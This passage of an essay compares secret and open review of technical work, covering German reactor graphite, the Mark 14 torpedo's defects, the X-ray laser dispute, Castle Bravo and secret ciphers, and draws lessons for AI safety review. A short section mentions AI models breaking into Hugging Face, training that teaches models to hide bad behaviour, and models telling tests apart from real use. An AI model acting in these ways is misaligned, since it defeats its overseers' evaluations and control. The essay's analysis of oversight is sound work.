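In the traditional account, Bothe's mistake led the Germans to give up on graphite. In Weart's version, they wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and from then on relied on heavy water, of which they never had enough. Heisenberg did much to spread this account after the war. The historian Mark Walker reports in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990) that Heisenberg blamed Bothe's measurement in his 1946 draft history of the programme. Bothe protested and Heisenberg changed the wording, but people around Heisenberg kept repeating the story.

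Walker argues that the Army knew about the error and chose heavy water because of cost. Boron-free graphite looked prohibitively expensive, a graphite reactor would need far more uranium and moderator, and Germany had occupied Norway and could expand the heavy-water plant there. Park and colleagues agree, adding that imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940 and that the steel industry was severely short of coke. They conclude that giving up graphite was rational.

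The Army's review is strong evidence for Walker, since it mentions the boron. The claim that nobody could make purer carbon is weaker. In 1947 a former director of the Siemens plant wrote to Heisenberg that his firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. Park and colleagues suspect that the director meant a heat treatment that removes most impurities but not boron, in which case asking would not have helped. But the letter suggests that the Army never asked its main supplier about purer graphite, whereas Szilard had pestered his suppliers for months.

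Insiders were able to find the error, as Hanle quickly did with a different instrument. Physicists in both countries shared an error in the scattering value, which came from a paper that Columbia physicists had published openly in 1935. A better figure, from Cambridge, had been in print since 1937, so publication alone did not correct the error.

The German programme decided against carbon on the basis of one measurement that nobody had repeated with purer material. Hanle's correction changed a sentence in the Army's review but not the decision. In an open field, Hanle could have published his objection, Bothe would have had to answer it, and other laboratories could have tested carbon made from sugar. They might still have concluded that Germany could not make enough of it.

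This case does not show how often secret research goes wrong. Historians kept returning to the measurement because Heisenberg had blamed it for the programme's failure, and all famous cases are subject to this kind of selection. The American project was also secret by then, so the two programmes cannot be used to compare secret work with open work. American investigators recovered 394 of the German programme's reports after the war, and rechecking a random sample of them would give a much better estimate of how often its scientists were wrong.

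## The American Mark 14 torpedo, 1941 to 1943

Wilhelm Hanle found the boron in Germany's graphite, but his finding did not change the Army's decision. During the same war, American submarine crews found faults in a secret weapon and got them corrected, though it took nearly 22 months.

The Mark 14 was the newest torpedo US submarines carried when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. At its usual setting it ran 4,500 yards at 46 knots. It had three serious defects. It ran too deep, its magnetic exploder often went off early or not at all, and its contact exploder tended to fail on a direct hit. Each defect hid the next, so the Navy found them one at a time.

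### A secret exploder and very few live shots

The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for torpedoes, and its station at Newport, Rhode Island, both designed and tested them. Newport had held a monopoly on American torpedo development and production since 1923, according to F. J. Milford's 1996 article for the Naval Submarine League.

The bureau was proudest of the Mark 6 exploder. Warships had armour on their sides but not underneath, so the bureau wanted the torpedo to explode below the keel. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field around it. When the torpedo entered the distorted field, the change induced a voltage in a coil, which released the firing pin. If the torpedo struck the hull instead, the impact released the same pin.

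Newport started work on the device in 1922, and in May 1926 a torpedo fitted with it sank an old submarine. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Navy's official history of the bureau, nobody ran another destructive test of it before the war. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, which partly defends the bureau, reports two live shots in 1926, only one of which exploded.

A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, so the Navy avoided destroying any. For practice, crews replaced the warhead with a liquid-filled head that emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated. They also set the torpedo to pass under the target ship. These shots tested neither the warhead nor the exploder, and nobody measured how far under the ship the torpedo went.

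The bureau feared that an enemy who knew about the exploder would find a way to defeat it, so until the summer of 1941 it hid the device from the fleet and issued a lookalike without the magnetic part. Britain, Germany and Italy already had magnetic exploders before the war. A former commander of the submarine force says in the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* that even when submarines received the Mark 6 exploder, the Navy at first told only commanding officers and torpedo officers how it worked.

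The bureau had one warning from a newcomer. In 1939 Newport reported unexplained early explosions, and the bureau arranged for a physicist to visit. In about a week he found four causes and reported that the engineers were not using proper tests. The bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

### Torpedoes that ran too deep

Crews began missing easy targets as soon as the war started. The Navy historian Samuel Cox writes in *H-008-3* (2017) that USS Sargo fired twelve torpedoes at four targets on 24 December 1941 and hit nothing.

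Newport already suspected from tests in October 1941 that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but the bureau did not tell the submarine force as a whole until the end of April 1942. Newport attributed the error to practice heads that were lighter than real warheads.

In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the Southwest Pacific, ran his own test without the bureau's approval. His staff hung a fishing net in Frenchman's Bay at Albany, Australia, and filled a practice head with calcium chloride solution to match the weight of a warhead, according to HistoryNet. On 20 June USS Skipjack fired a torpedo from 850 yards, set to run at 10 feet, and it cut the net at 25 feet. Two more shots the next day ran 8 and 11 feet too deep. The three shots averaged about 11 feet too deep.

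According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, the bureau rejected the result, objecting to the balance of the test torpedoes, and suggested that Lockwood save his scarce supply. He repeated the test with USS Saury on 18 July. The database WW2DB lists four shots, of which one missed the net and three went through it at 21 feet. The Australian society lists five, all too deep. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then ordered the bureau to look again, and on 1 August it confirmed that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep. Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes before Lockwood's tests.

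Newport had missed most of the error because of where it measured the pressure. A torpedo's depth gear worked out its depth from water pressure, but water flowing past a moving body presses on it unevenly. Milford calculates that at 45 knots the full pressure of the oncoming water equals that of 88 feet of depth. An error of a tenth of that would put a torpedo almost nine feet off its set depth. The gear sat near the tail, where the flow lowered the pressure, so it steered the torpedo deeper until the reading matched the setting.

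Newport checked the torpedo's depth with a recorder that, like the torpedo's depth control, measured water pressure. Newport had mounted the recorder where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount as at the depth control, so the two instruments agreed and both were wrong. Testing the recorder in a tank of still water could not reveal the error, which appeared only when the torpedo was moving at speed.

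Newport had occasionally fired torpedoes through nets before the war. When the nets and the recorder gave different depths, it discounted the nets because currents made them hang unevenly. In 1938 a destroyer command off California found that half its practice torpedoes had failed, and many came up with mud on their heads from water 90 feet deep. The bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

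### Explosions that came too early

Early in 1942 the bureau suggested setting torpedoes to pass ten feet below a ship's keel. Because of the hidden depth error, they passed about twenty feet below, often too far for the magnetic exploder to work. Crews therefore had little chance to learn how the exploder behaved at the right depth.

After August 1942 they corrected for the error, and torpedoes began to explode as much as 50 feet short of the ship. Through a periscope this looked like a hit, because the blast came on time and a column of water hid the target, so skippers reported sinking ships that were undamaged. Submariners believed about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau, relying on combat reports, estimated no more than 2%.

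The exploder's performance also depended on latitude. Its coil sensed changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. Where the earth's field is steep, as at Newport, these changes are sharpest right under the keel. Nearer the equator the field is flatter, and the signal is weaker and less centered under the keel. Newport had done most of its tests at a single magnetic latitude.

On 9 April 1943 USS Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit, according to Cox, but they exploded early and lightly damaged one carrier. By then Lockwood commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, and American codebreakers were reading Japanese radio reports of the early explosions, which gave him evidence beyond what his crews could see. He took this to Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, who ordered the magnetic part switched off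 on 24 June 1943. The official history dates the order a month later, but most accounts give June.

The next day, the bureau asked why. Nimitz answered that the exploder was ineffective and that the conditions for using it were impractical, according to another article for the Naval Submarine League. Sargo's skipper had switched off his magnetic exploder eighteen months earlier and got into considerable trouble for it. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, a torpedo designer who by then commanded the Southwest Pacific submarines, was outside Nimitz's authority and kept the magnetic exploder in use until the following winter.

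### Direct hits that did nothing

With the magnetic part off, crews relied on the contact exploder. On 24 July 1943 USS Tinosa attacked the Tonan Maru No. 3, a 19,000-ton Japanese tanker, and stopped it with early shots. Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit then fired nine more torpedoes at the disabled ship. All nine hit and none exploded, according to the patrol report that the Submarine Force Museum quotes, though the naval database *Allied Warships* counts eight duds. One leapt clear of the water after striking the hull, and Daspit wrote, "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this." He took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where an inspection found nothing wrong with it.

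Lockwood then had torpedoes with live warheads fired at the underwater cliffs of Kahoolawe, a Hawaiian island. One of the two or three shots (accounts differ) failed to explode. Divers recovered the dud, and technicians who took it apart found that the firing pin had moved but had not struck the cap hard enough to set it off.

To repeat the failure cheaply, the base filled warheads with cinder concrete, fitted them with exploders and dropped them 90 feet onto a steel plate. They landed at about 45 knots, almost exactly the torpedo's speed. The official history gives the height as 900 feet, which must be a slip. Seven of the first ten exploders failed. When the team tilted the plate to make the warheads strike at an angle, every exploder worked, which explained why poorly aimed shots had sunk ships while perfect ones had bounced off.

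The firing pin slid at right angles to the torpedo's course. In a square hit, the torpedo slowed at about 500 times the acceleration of gravity, which pressed the pin against its guides and created 190 pounds of friction, more than the spring could overcome. Milford adds that the guides also bent. The mechanism had worked in a torpedo running at 33.5 knots, but the forces rise with the square of the speed, so at 46 knots they were almost twice as large. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but the torpedoes then became faster.

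The Pearl Harbor team made the firing pins lighter. USS Barb sailed on 30 September 1943 with 20 modified torpedoes, and by mid-October every submarine leaving the base carried them. Meanwhile, the Bureau of Ordnance fired torpedoes at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay and reached the same diagnosis. It later combined the lighter pin with a stronger spring.

The crews' reports had been no help in measuring this defect. In mid-1943 Lockwood's command reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, presumably because skippers had recorded many duds as misses.

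### Why the bureau resisted

Secrecy kept the exploder away from the crews who would have noticed its faults first, but secrecy alone does not explain the failure. The Japanese navy kept its Type 93 torpedo so secret that most of a ship's crew did not know it ran on oxygen, yet the navy fired it at real target ships before the war, and it was reliable. In the United States, the Naval Research Laboratory shared all its radar work with the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1937. Both projects stayed secret from the enemy without leaving one group to judge its own tests.

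The Navy had no rival torpedo laboratory to repeat Newport's tests, so complaints went back to the people who had designed the weapon. Their confidence was understandable, since they had years of good test results and Lockwood's evidence was three holes in a fishing net. But Admiral William Blandy, the bureau's chief, later told Newport that much of the testing should have been done years before. He ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device until it had passed tests as close to battle conditions as possible.

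The bureau also tended to blame the crews. Some of its officers defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss". They had some reason for doubt, since some skippers hit with more than 60% of their shots and others, using the same equipment, with fewer than 10%. But a former officer of USS Trigger recalls in American Heritage's *Culpable Negligence* that successful skippers set their torpedoes shallower than instructed and left this out of their reports, because admitting it would have brought censure. The bureau therefore saw better results than its instructions would have produced.

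### Submariners as outside reviewers

Submariners served in the same Navy as the bureau and worked under the same secrecy, so they were not outsiders as an academic critic is to an AI company. But they did not answer to the bureau, and their lives depended on whether the torpedo worked. Lockwood could borrow a submarine and a net without the bureau's permission, and he could appeal to Nimitz and King, who could overrule it. His test was also easy to understand, since a hole in a net at 25 feet proved the torpedo ran too deep, even though nobody yet knew why. Milford cautions that submariners later exaggerated their part and played down Newport's, but their tests did force the bureau to confront the problem each time.

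In an AI company, the closest equivalent to the submarine crews is probably the staff who use unreleased models for their daily work. They may see failures that the safety team's tests miss. But they and the safety team answer to the same chief executive, so they have no separate authority to appeal to, as the crews had in Nimitz.

Some alignment failures are obvious. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, people could see that something had gone wrong without a theory of alignment. Failures are harder to detect when a training method teaches a model to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Submarine crews had a similar problem with torpedoes that exploded before reaching the target, because they could not tell these explosions from hits by watching. Codebreakers settled the matter with evidence from the target's side, by reading Japanese signals. The equivalent for a model would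 be reading its internal workings, which researchers cannot yet do as clearly as the codebreakers read those signals.

Blandy's remedy of realistic testing also applies only partly to AI models. A heavier practice head was enough to make a torpedo run as it would in battle, but a model may distinguish even a realistic test from real use.

The Mark 14's defects hid one another, and failures in AI safeguards can be hidden in the same way. Companies combine safeguards, for example by training a model to behave well and also having a second system block harmful actions. If the second system works, staff may learn little about whether the training did. The contact exploder's failure became clear only after Nimitz had the magnetic one switched off. This is a reason to test each safeguard with the others disabled, in a setting where a failure can do no harm.

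Users also cannot report a failure that kills them. Mark 14 torpedoes sometimes circled back toward the submarine that fired them, a fault the Navy never completely fixed. This happened to USS Trigger in October 1942, and one of her former officers believes the crew survived only because the torpedo exploded too soon. Circling torpedoes, one of them a newer electric model, sank USS Tullibee and USS Tang in 1944. The Navy learned the cause from the few survivors after they returned from Japanese prison camps after the war.

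## The X-ray laser and peer review between rival weapons laboratories

The US Navy had no second torpedo laboratory that could repeat Newport's tests, but the government did pay for a second nuclear weapons laboratory. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, had designed the first atomic bombs, and in 1952 a second design laboratory opened at Livermore, in California, to push ahead with the hydrogen bomb. According to the American Physical Society's *Secrecy and Physics*, the historian Peter Galison thinks the underlying reason for opening it was the mistrust that secrecy can cause. For the next forty years, each laboratory had the knowledge to find faults in the other's designs and a good reason to look for them.

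### Referees with security clearances

Weapons physicists could not publish secret work in ordinary journals, so they set up their own system. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes a classified community with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. Physicists with clearances could read each other's papers, hear each other's talks and raise objections. The government also consulted cleared scientists from elsewhere. The best known are the members of the JASON group, mostly university professors, who advise the Defense and Energy Departments on technical questions.

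Peer review between Los Alamos and Livermore was somewhere between insider review and outside scrutiny. A Los Alamos physicist did not answer to Livermore's director, but both laboratories got most of their money from the Energy Department, and the University of California managed both.

During the Cold War the two laboratories also held formal design competitions between a team from each, with a nuclear test as the final check, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). The report's committee called a nuclear test in some sense the ultimate "peer review". The United States stopped testing in 1992, and the laboratories have since relied much more on expert judgement, within each laboratory and between them. In 2015 the committee considered this peer review robust but found that design competition was not.

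### A laser powered by a bomb

In a laser, energy from outside puts many atoms into an excited state, and light passing through them triggers more light of the same kind. This is much harder with X-rays than with visible light, because the atoms need more energy and stay excited for a far shorter time. The energy has to arrive in one enormous burst. In the early 1970s, two Livermore physicists, George Chapline and Lowell Wood, realised that a nuclear explosion could supply it. The bomb's X-rays would excite the atoms in thin rods placed around it, and each rod would send a beam along its length before the blast destroyed it.

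In February 1981 the magazine *Aviation Week* published a leaked plan for a bomb in space that would power some 50 laser rods, each aimed at a different missile, according to the science writer Jeff Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser*. Edward Teller, a founder of Livermore and a leading figure in developing the hydrogen bomb, promoted the idea to President Ronald Reagan. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles.

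The X-ray laser's military value depended on its brightness, the power a beam delivers within a given angle. A rod could work as a laser and still be far too dim to damage a missile thousands of kilometres away. The physicists could measure brightness only in a few underground tests in Nevada.

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September 1978 | Diablo Hawk | Equipment failed |
| 14 November 1980 | Dauphin | Two designs both appeared to work |
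| 26 March 1983 | Cabra | Sensors failed |
| 16 December 1983 | Romano | Further evidence of a laser beam |
| 2 August 1984 | Correo (Los Alamos) | Little or no sign of a beam |
| 23 March 1985 | Cottage | Very bright beam reported, then doubted |
| 28 December 1985 | Goldstone | Beam dimmer than physicists had thought |

### Mirrors that glowed

The main instrument measured the beam indirectly, by recording light from beryllium reflectors that the beam had struck. In the months after the Romano test, a Livermore scientist, George Maenchen, circulated a memo saying that the explosion might make the reflectors give off light of their own. Nobody had calibrated them for this, so nobody could tell how much of the signal came from the laser.

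Los Alamos ran its own nuclear tests, so it could check Livermore's results independently. It added a laser to its Correo test and measured the output by different methods, which suggested little or no lasing. After the Cottage test, its physicists reviewed Livermore's results, noticed the same problem Maenchen had, and added the missing calibration to a test they were already preparing. The reflectors contained oxygen, which glowed when heated and inflated the reading.

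On 12 November 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported that classified reviews had cast doubt on the laser's success. Two members of Congress then asked for an inquiry by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) rejects the newspaper's phrase "design flaw" but confirms that past calculations of the beam's absolute power were inaccurate. It credits Livermore's own scientists with raising the question. Livermore had presented results to the SDI office in June 1985 and gave a second briefing with revised figures in July, about nineteen months after Romano. Press accounts instead said that Livermore's speaker showed the old charts in July, which infuriated people who knew about the problem.

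The auditors interviewed every critic the newspaper had named. None doubted that the rods had produced a laser beam, and most supported the programme. But Paul Robinson, a Los Alamos manager, had reportedly written to Livermore that his colleagues doubted there had been a beam, and that Livermore's managers were losing credibility by failing to stand up to Teller and Wood. The accounts may well differ because people write more bluntly to a rival than they speak to an auditor.

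GAO could not explain its conclusion about the design flaw in an unclassified document, so the public had to trust the auditors, who had in turn trusted the physicists.

Closed review found this error fairly quickly, considering that each experiment required a nuclear explosion. Maenchen's memo shows that an insider could see the problem without help from Los Alamos, but Livermore still reported a very bright beam the year after his warning. It is unclear from the unclassified record whether the Los Alamos measurements, Livermore's own analysis or the advisers' reviews led the laboratory to change its figures.

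### Woodruff's unsent letters

Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons design at Livermore, was worried about what officials in Washington were hearing. On 22 December 1983, six days after the Romano test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser. He said test measurements of three factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction that called the agreement "qualitative" and said critical experiments had to come before any engineering. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it.

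A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms-control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a far brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that one device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. The concept had not been tried in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted a reply that called such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel stopped that letter too, this time because it discussed budgets, and told Woodruff to make his case in person.

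Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours but left nothing in writing, and he never discussed the letter with McFarlane. In April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, using test results that Livermore later found to be wrong. Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey. He resigned his post that October. In 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California, and another member of Congress asked the auditors to investigate.

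GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) supports Woodruff less than his story might suggest. Livermore's official representatives, including Woodruff, had made claims similar to most of those he objected to. Sixteen days after the date on his first unsent correction, he himself told Keyworth and other officials that two of Teller's three factors were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The auditors found no accepted numerical threshold for "quantitative" agreement, and Livermore scientists they interviewed disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate.

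The comparison was seriously limited because GAO took the official statements as its standard without checking whether they were true, so it could not show whether Livermore as a whole was too hopeful. Woodruff also depended on continued funding for the programme, which may be why he was more cautious in his drafts than in his presentations. In 1989 a congressman called the report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and demanded a retraction, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), but the auditors stood by it.

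An Energy Department investigator reported that the officials who had heard Teller and Wood did not feel misled. This is easier to believe of Keyworth, a physicist who had led a division at Los Alamos and knew Teller as an optimist, than of Nitze or McFarlane, who had no such background. A second investigator found that Batzel had acted within his rights but that a fuller written record would have been better.

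By then Teller's access had already helped the programme. By one account, he told a meeting of the SDI office in September 1985 that Reagan had agreed to another $100 million for the laser, and the office's head found the money without checking the claim. The auditors' 1986 figures are consistent with that account. They list $38 million in Pentagon money for the weapons laboratories that year and a proposal to transfer $62 million more, for a total of $100 million, most of it meant for Livermore.

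### The American Physical Society's panel

Reagan's speech had divided physicists, and in November 1983 the council of the American Physical Society, their professional body, authorised a study of directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams. Physics Today reports that Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, endorsed the plan for an independent and impartial study. The council hoped the study group would get access to classified information, and its 17 members did. The physicists Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the group.

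The society published the 424-page report in April 1987, about eighteen months later than first planned. According to The Scientist's *APS*, the report's main quantitative conclusion was that the technology would have to improve by factors of between 100 and a million or more before the weapons would perform acceptably. Even if performance doubled every year, a hundredfold improvement would take almost seven years and a millionfold one about twenty. The group also said that many of the physical concepts behind the X-ray laser still needed validation before anyone could evaluate its use in missile defence.

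The group also estimated that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could work. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* conceded that the group had outlined the scientific problems respectably but said it had not substantiated this estimate. The objection has some force, because forecasting how long research will take depends much more on judgement than measuring a shortfall in power does.

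According to The Scientist's *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, the only technical challenge to the report came from two SDI scientists, Wood at Livermore and Gregory Canavan at Los Alamos. Los Alamos published Canavan's 70-page reply within weeks, and in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (1987) Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel argued over whether the panel had been too pessimistic. The two laboratories had competed over the X-ray laser, but SDI funded both, so they had much more reason to criticise each other's devices than to question the programme. The American Physical Society had no such stake, and its panel reached its conclusion without running its own experiments.

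### Castle Bravo and the fear of burning the air

Thirty years earlier, the weapons laboratories had made a much more dangerous error that no reviewer caught. On 1 March 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo, Los Alamos detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any US nuclear test. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

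The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron and splits into helium and tritium. The tritium then fuses with the deuterium and releases a very fast neutron. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron (n) breaks that up as well:

n + lithium-7 → helium-4 + tritium + n

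The reaction supplied extra tritium and gave a neutron back. More fusion followed, and the additional fast neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

Los Alamos had able reviewers, but they checked the yield without correcting the assumption about lithium-7. Another physicist repeating the calculation with the same list of reactions would have got the same answer. Livermore was then only eighteen months old, and its own hydrogen bomb in that series of tests gave about a tenth of the expected yield.

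An earlier calculation had turned out right. In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. The physicist Hans Bethe soon concluded that it could not. In a secret 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained why. The reaction could spread only if the burning region gained energy faster than it lost it, and they found that, at any temperature, hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusing nitrogen could replace it.

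In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the two cases, in which physicists got one important calculation right and the other wrong. He thinks such a record was not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on, though he does not infer that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 50%.

Two cases give very little information about an error rate. If each calculation has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in two is 1 − (1 − p)², which is about one in forty even when p is 1.3%. Similarly, the chance of at least one correct calculation is about one in forty when p is 98.7%. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 1.3% to 98.7%, which covers almost every possible error rate. The sample is also biased, because Bravo is famous for being wrong, and nobody would have survived to record the error if the atmosphere had ignited.

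The calculations also had different aims. Bravo's designers wanted a best estimate of the yield, so omitting any reaction could make it wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues only needed to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and they deliberately chose assumptions that favoured ignition. That made their conclusion safer than an ordinary prediction, though omitting an important enough reaction could still have overturned it. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

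Ord's comparison gives a good reason not to rely on a calculation merely because able colleagues have checked it, but it is not enough to estimate how often such checks fail.

### When closed review worked

Los Alamos was a useful critic of the X-ray laser because it knew as much as Livermore about bombs and instruments and could run its own nuclear tests. A university physicist might have guessed that the reflectors were glowing but could not have tested the idea. Los Alamos also competed with Livermore for prestige and money, which gave its staff a motive to look for faults. Even a rival with equal knowledge may miss a mistake, because people trained on the same data may omit the same reaction, as the lithium-7 case suggests.

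Critics also need a way to reach decision-makers, and here the system worked badly. Technical objections reached the programme's managers, who took them into account in later tests. But Teller could write directly to the president's advisers, while Woodruff needed his director's consent to contradict Teller in writing. Congress began to ask questions only after newspapers had reported the dispute.

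AI companies have rivals with the knowledge and motive to find fault, but no company lets a competitor work freely with its unreleased models, and it would have sound commercial reasons to refuse. Embedded evaluators may get closer to the models, but like Woodruff, they might find a serious problem and be unable to tell anyone outside the company without its permission.

In July 1988, after Woodruff's complaint had become public, Energy Secretary John Herrington warned weapons scientists not to disagree in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* reports that he wanted such disputes argued out inside the laboratory. Batzel had stopped Woodruff's letters there.

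## Secret and public ciphers

Los Alamos and Livermore tested too few X-ray lasers for anyone to work out how often closed review fails. Cryptography offers better evidence, because designers have produced hundreds of ciphers, some in secret and some in public, and an outsider who breaks one can prove it.

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, a secret number. An attacker breaks it by reading messages or recovering the key with much less work than trying every possible key. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) point out in *CryptanalysisBench* that a computer can check a practical attack automatically, which is true of very few research tasks. The attack either wins a precisely defined game against the cipher or fails, whereas alignment research has no test as decisive.

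The verdict is this clear only for attacks that somebody can run. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that Claude found on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Nobody can carry out the attack, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. Claude found it in a week, and two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

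Cryptographers have long advised designers to make ciphers that stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about them except the key. This is the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in a French military journal in 1883 that a cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Users can change a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a design built into millions of devices takes years. A designer can follow the principle and still keep the cipher secret, but then only insiders can check whether the cipher meets it.

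### Ciphers that fell once outsiders saw them

The GSM mobile phone standard used two secret ciphers from the late 1980s, A5/1 and a weaker export version, A5/2. An outline of A5/1 leaked in 1994, and in 1999 outsiders recovered both designs in full from a phone. Cryptographers broke A5/2 within weeks and published a fast attack on A5/1 within about a year.

The Mifare Classic, a contactless card that many cities adopted for public transport, came out in 1994 with a secret cipher and a 48-bit key. In 2007 researchers worked out much of the cipher by photographing the chip's layers under a microscope. A Dutch university team broke it the following year. The manufacturer sued to stop them from publishing, but lost.

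TETRA is a European radio standard for police, emergency services and some industrial systems. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* dates the standard's ciphers to the mid-1990s. ETSI, the European standards body responsible for TETRA, decided to publish them only after three Dutch researchers extracted them from a radio in 2022. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) presented the first public in-depth analysis of TETRA's security.

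The researchers found that one of the ciphers, TEA1, discards most of its 80-bit key. The website Crypto Museum shows that the cipher feeds the key byte by byte into a register that holds only 32 bits. This leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys instead of more than a million billion billion. The researchers needed less than a minute to find the right one, according to *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*.

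| Cipher | In use from | Outsiders recovered the design | Years secret | Time to a published break | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 (phones) | Late 1980s | 1999 | About 12 | Within about a year | Disputed |
| A5/2 (phones, export) | Late 1980s | 1999 | About 10 | Weeks | Deliberate |
| Mifare Classic (cards) | 1994 | 2007–2008 | About 13 | Months | Poor design |
| TEA1 (radios) | Mid-1990s | 2022 | About 27 | Part of the same project | Deliberate |

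ETSI denies that TEA1 has a backdoor. In *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, the security writer Bruce Schneier says he thinks intelligence agencies weakened the cipher on purpose to make eavesdropping easy. An ETSI official later confirmed in an interview that the key was shorter than advertised. He said the group in charge of TETRA had not known this until the cipher's designers, a separate ETSI committee, delivered the software.

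Deliberate weaknesses differ from shared blind spots because some insiders know about them. More insider review would not have helped TEA1's users, since the people who knew did not intend to tell them. Secrecy probably did not keep out the strongest attackers either. In slides for a 2023 conference talk, Meijer judged that such attackers probably already had the TETRA specifications, through theft or from manufacturers in their own countries.

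These four ciphers are well known because they fell, so they cannot show how many secret ciphers are sound.

### DES and the attack its designers already knew

At least one closed group knew far more than its outside critics. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, around 1974, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government. The government adopted DES as a national standard in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and each round uses S-boxes, small tables that replace one group of bits with another. Outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables, because nobody would explain how the designers had chosen them.

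In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Biham and Shamir published a new kind of attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference through the cipher's rounds. Some differences come out more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key. The method broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. It could also break versions with up to 15 rounds with less work than trying all 2⁵⁶ keys.

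The full 16 rounds resisted the attack suspiciously well. When Biham and Shamir were about to publish their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that his team had known of the attack in 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Coppersmith estimated that a successful attack would need more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen messages, or about a million gigabytes. The NSA had asked IBM to keep the method secret because it worked against many other ciphers.

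DES is good evidence that able people working in secret can avoid an error that public researchers would not have noticed for another 16 years. Outside scrutiny in the 1970s would not have improved the S-boxes, and a committee of academics might have made them worse.

The outside critics were right about the key length. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued that 56 bits was too short, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days. Diffie and Hellman could make this argument because the government had published the cipher, although not the reasons for its design.

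Keeping the attack secret also hurt other designers. Biham and Shamir developed the first version of their method to attack FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the 1980s whose designers could not learn what IBM knew. Similarly, an AI company that privately discovered how a common training method goes wrong could protect its own models and leave its competitors exposed.

### The Clipper review

In 1993 the American government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls, and planned to keep a copy of each chip's key for the police. The chip's cipher, Skipjack, came from the NSA and was classified. To reassure the public, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited eleven experts to examine it. They would need security clearances and could announce their findings but not reveal how the cipher worked, and six declined.

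The other five met NIST and NSA officials for a few days in June, according to a message that Farber (1993) posted to a mailing list. Their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning et al., 1993) appeared about five weeks later and found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by a shortcut. Not all five were strictly outsiders, since one worked at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, and another at AT&T, which was planning to sell telephones containing the chip.

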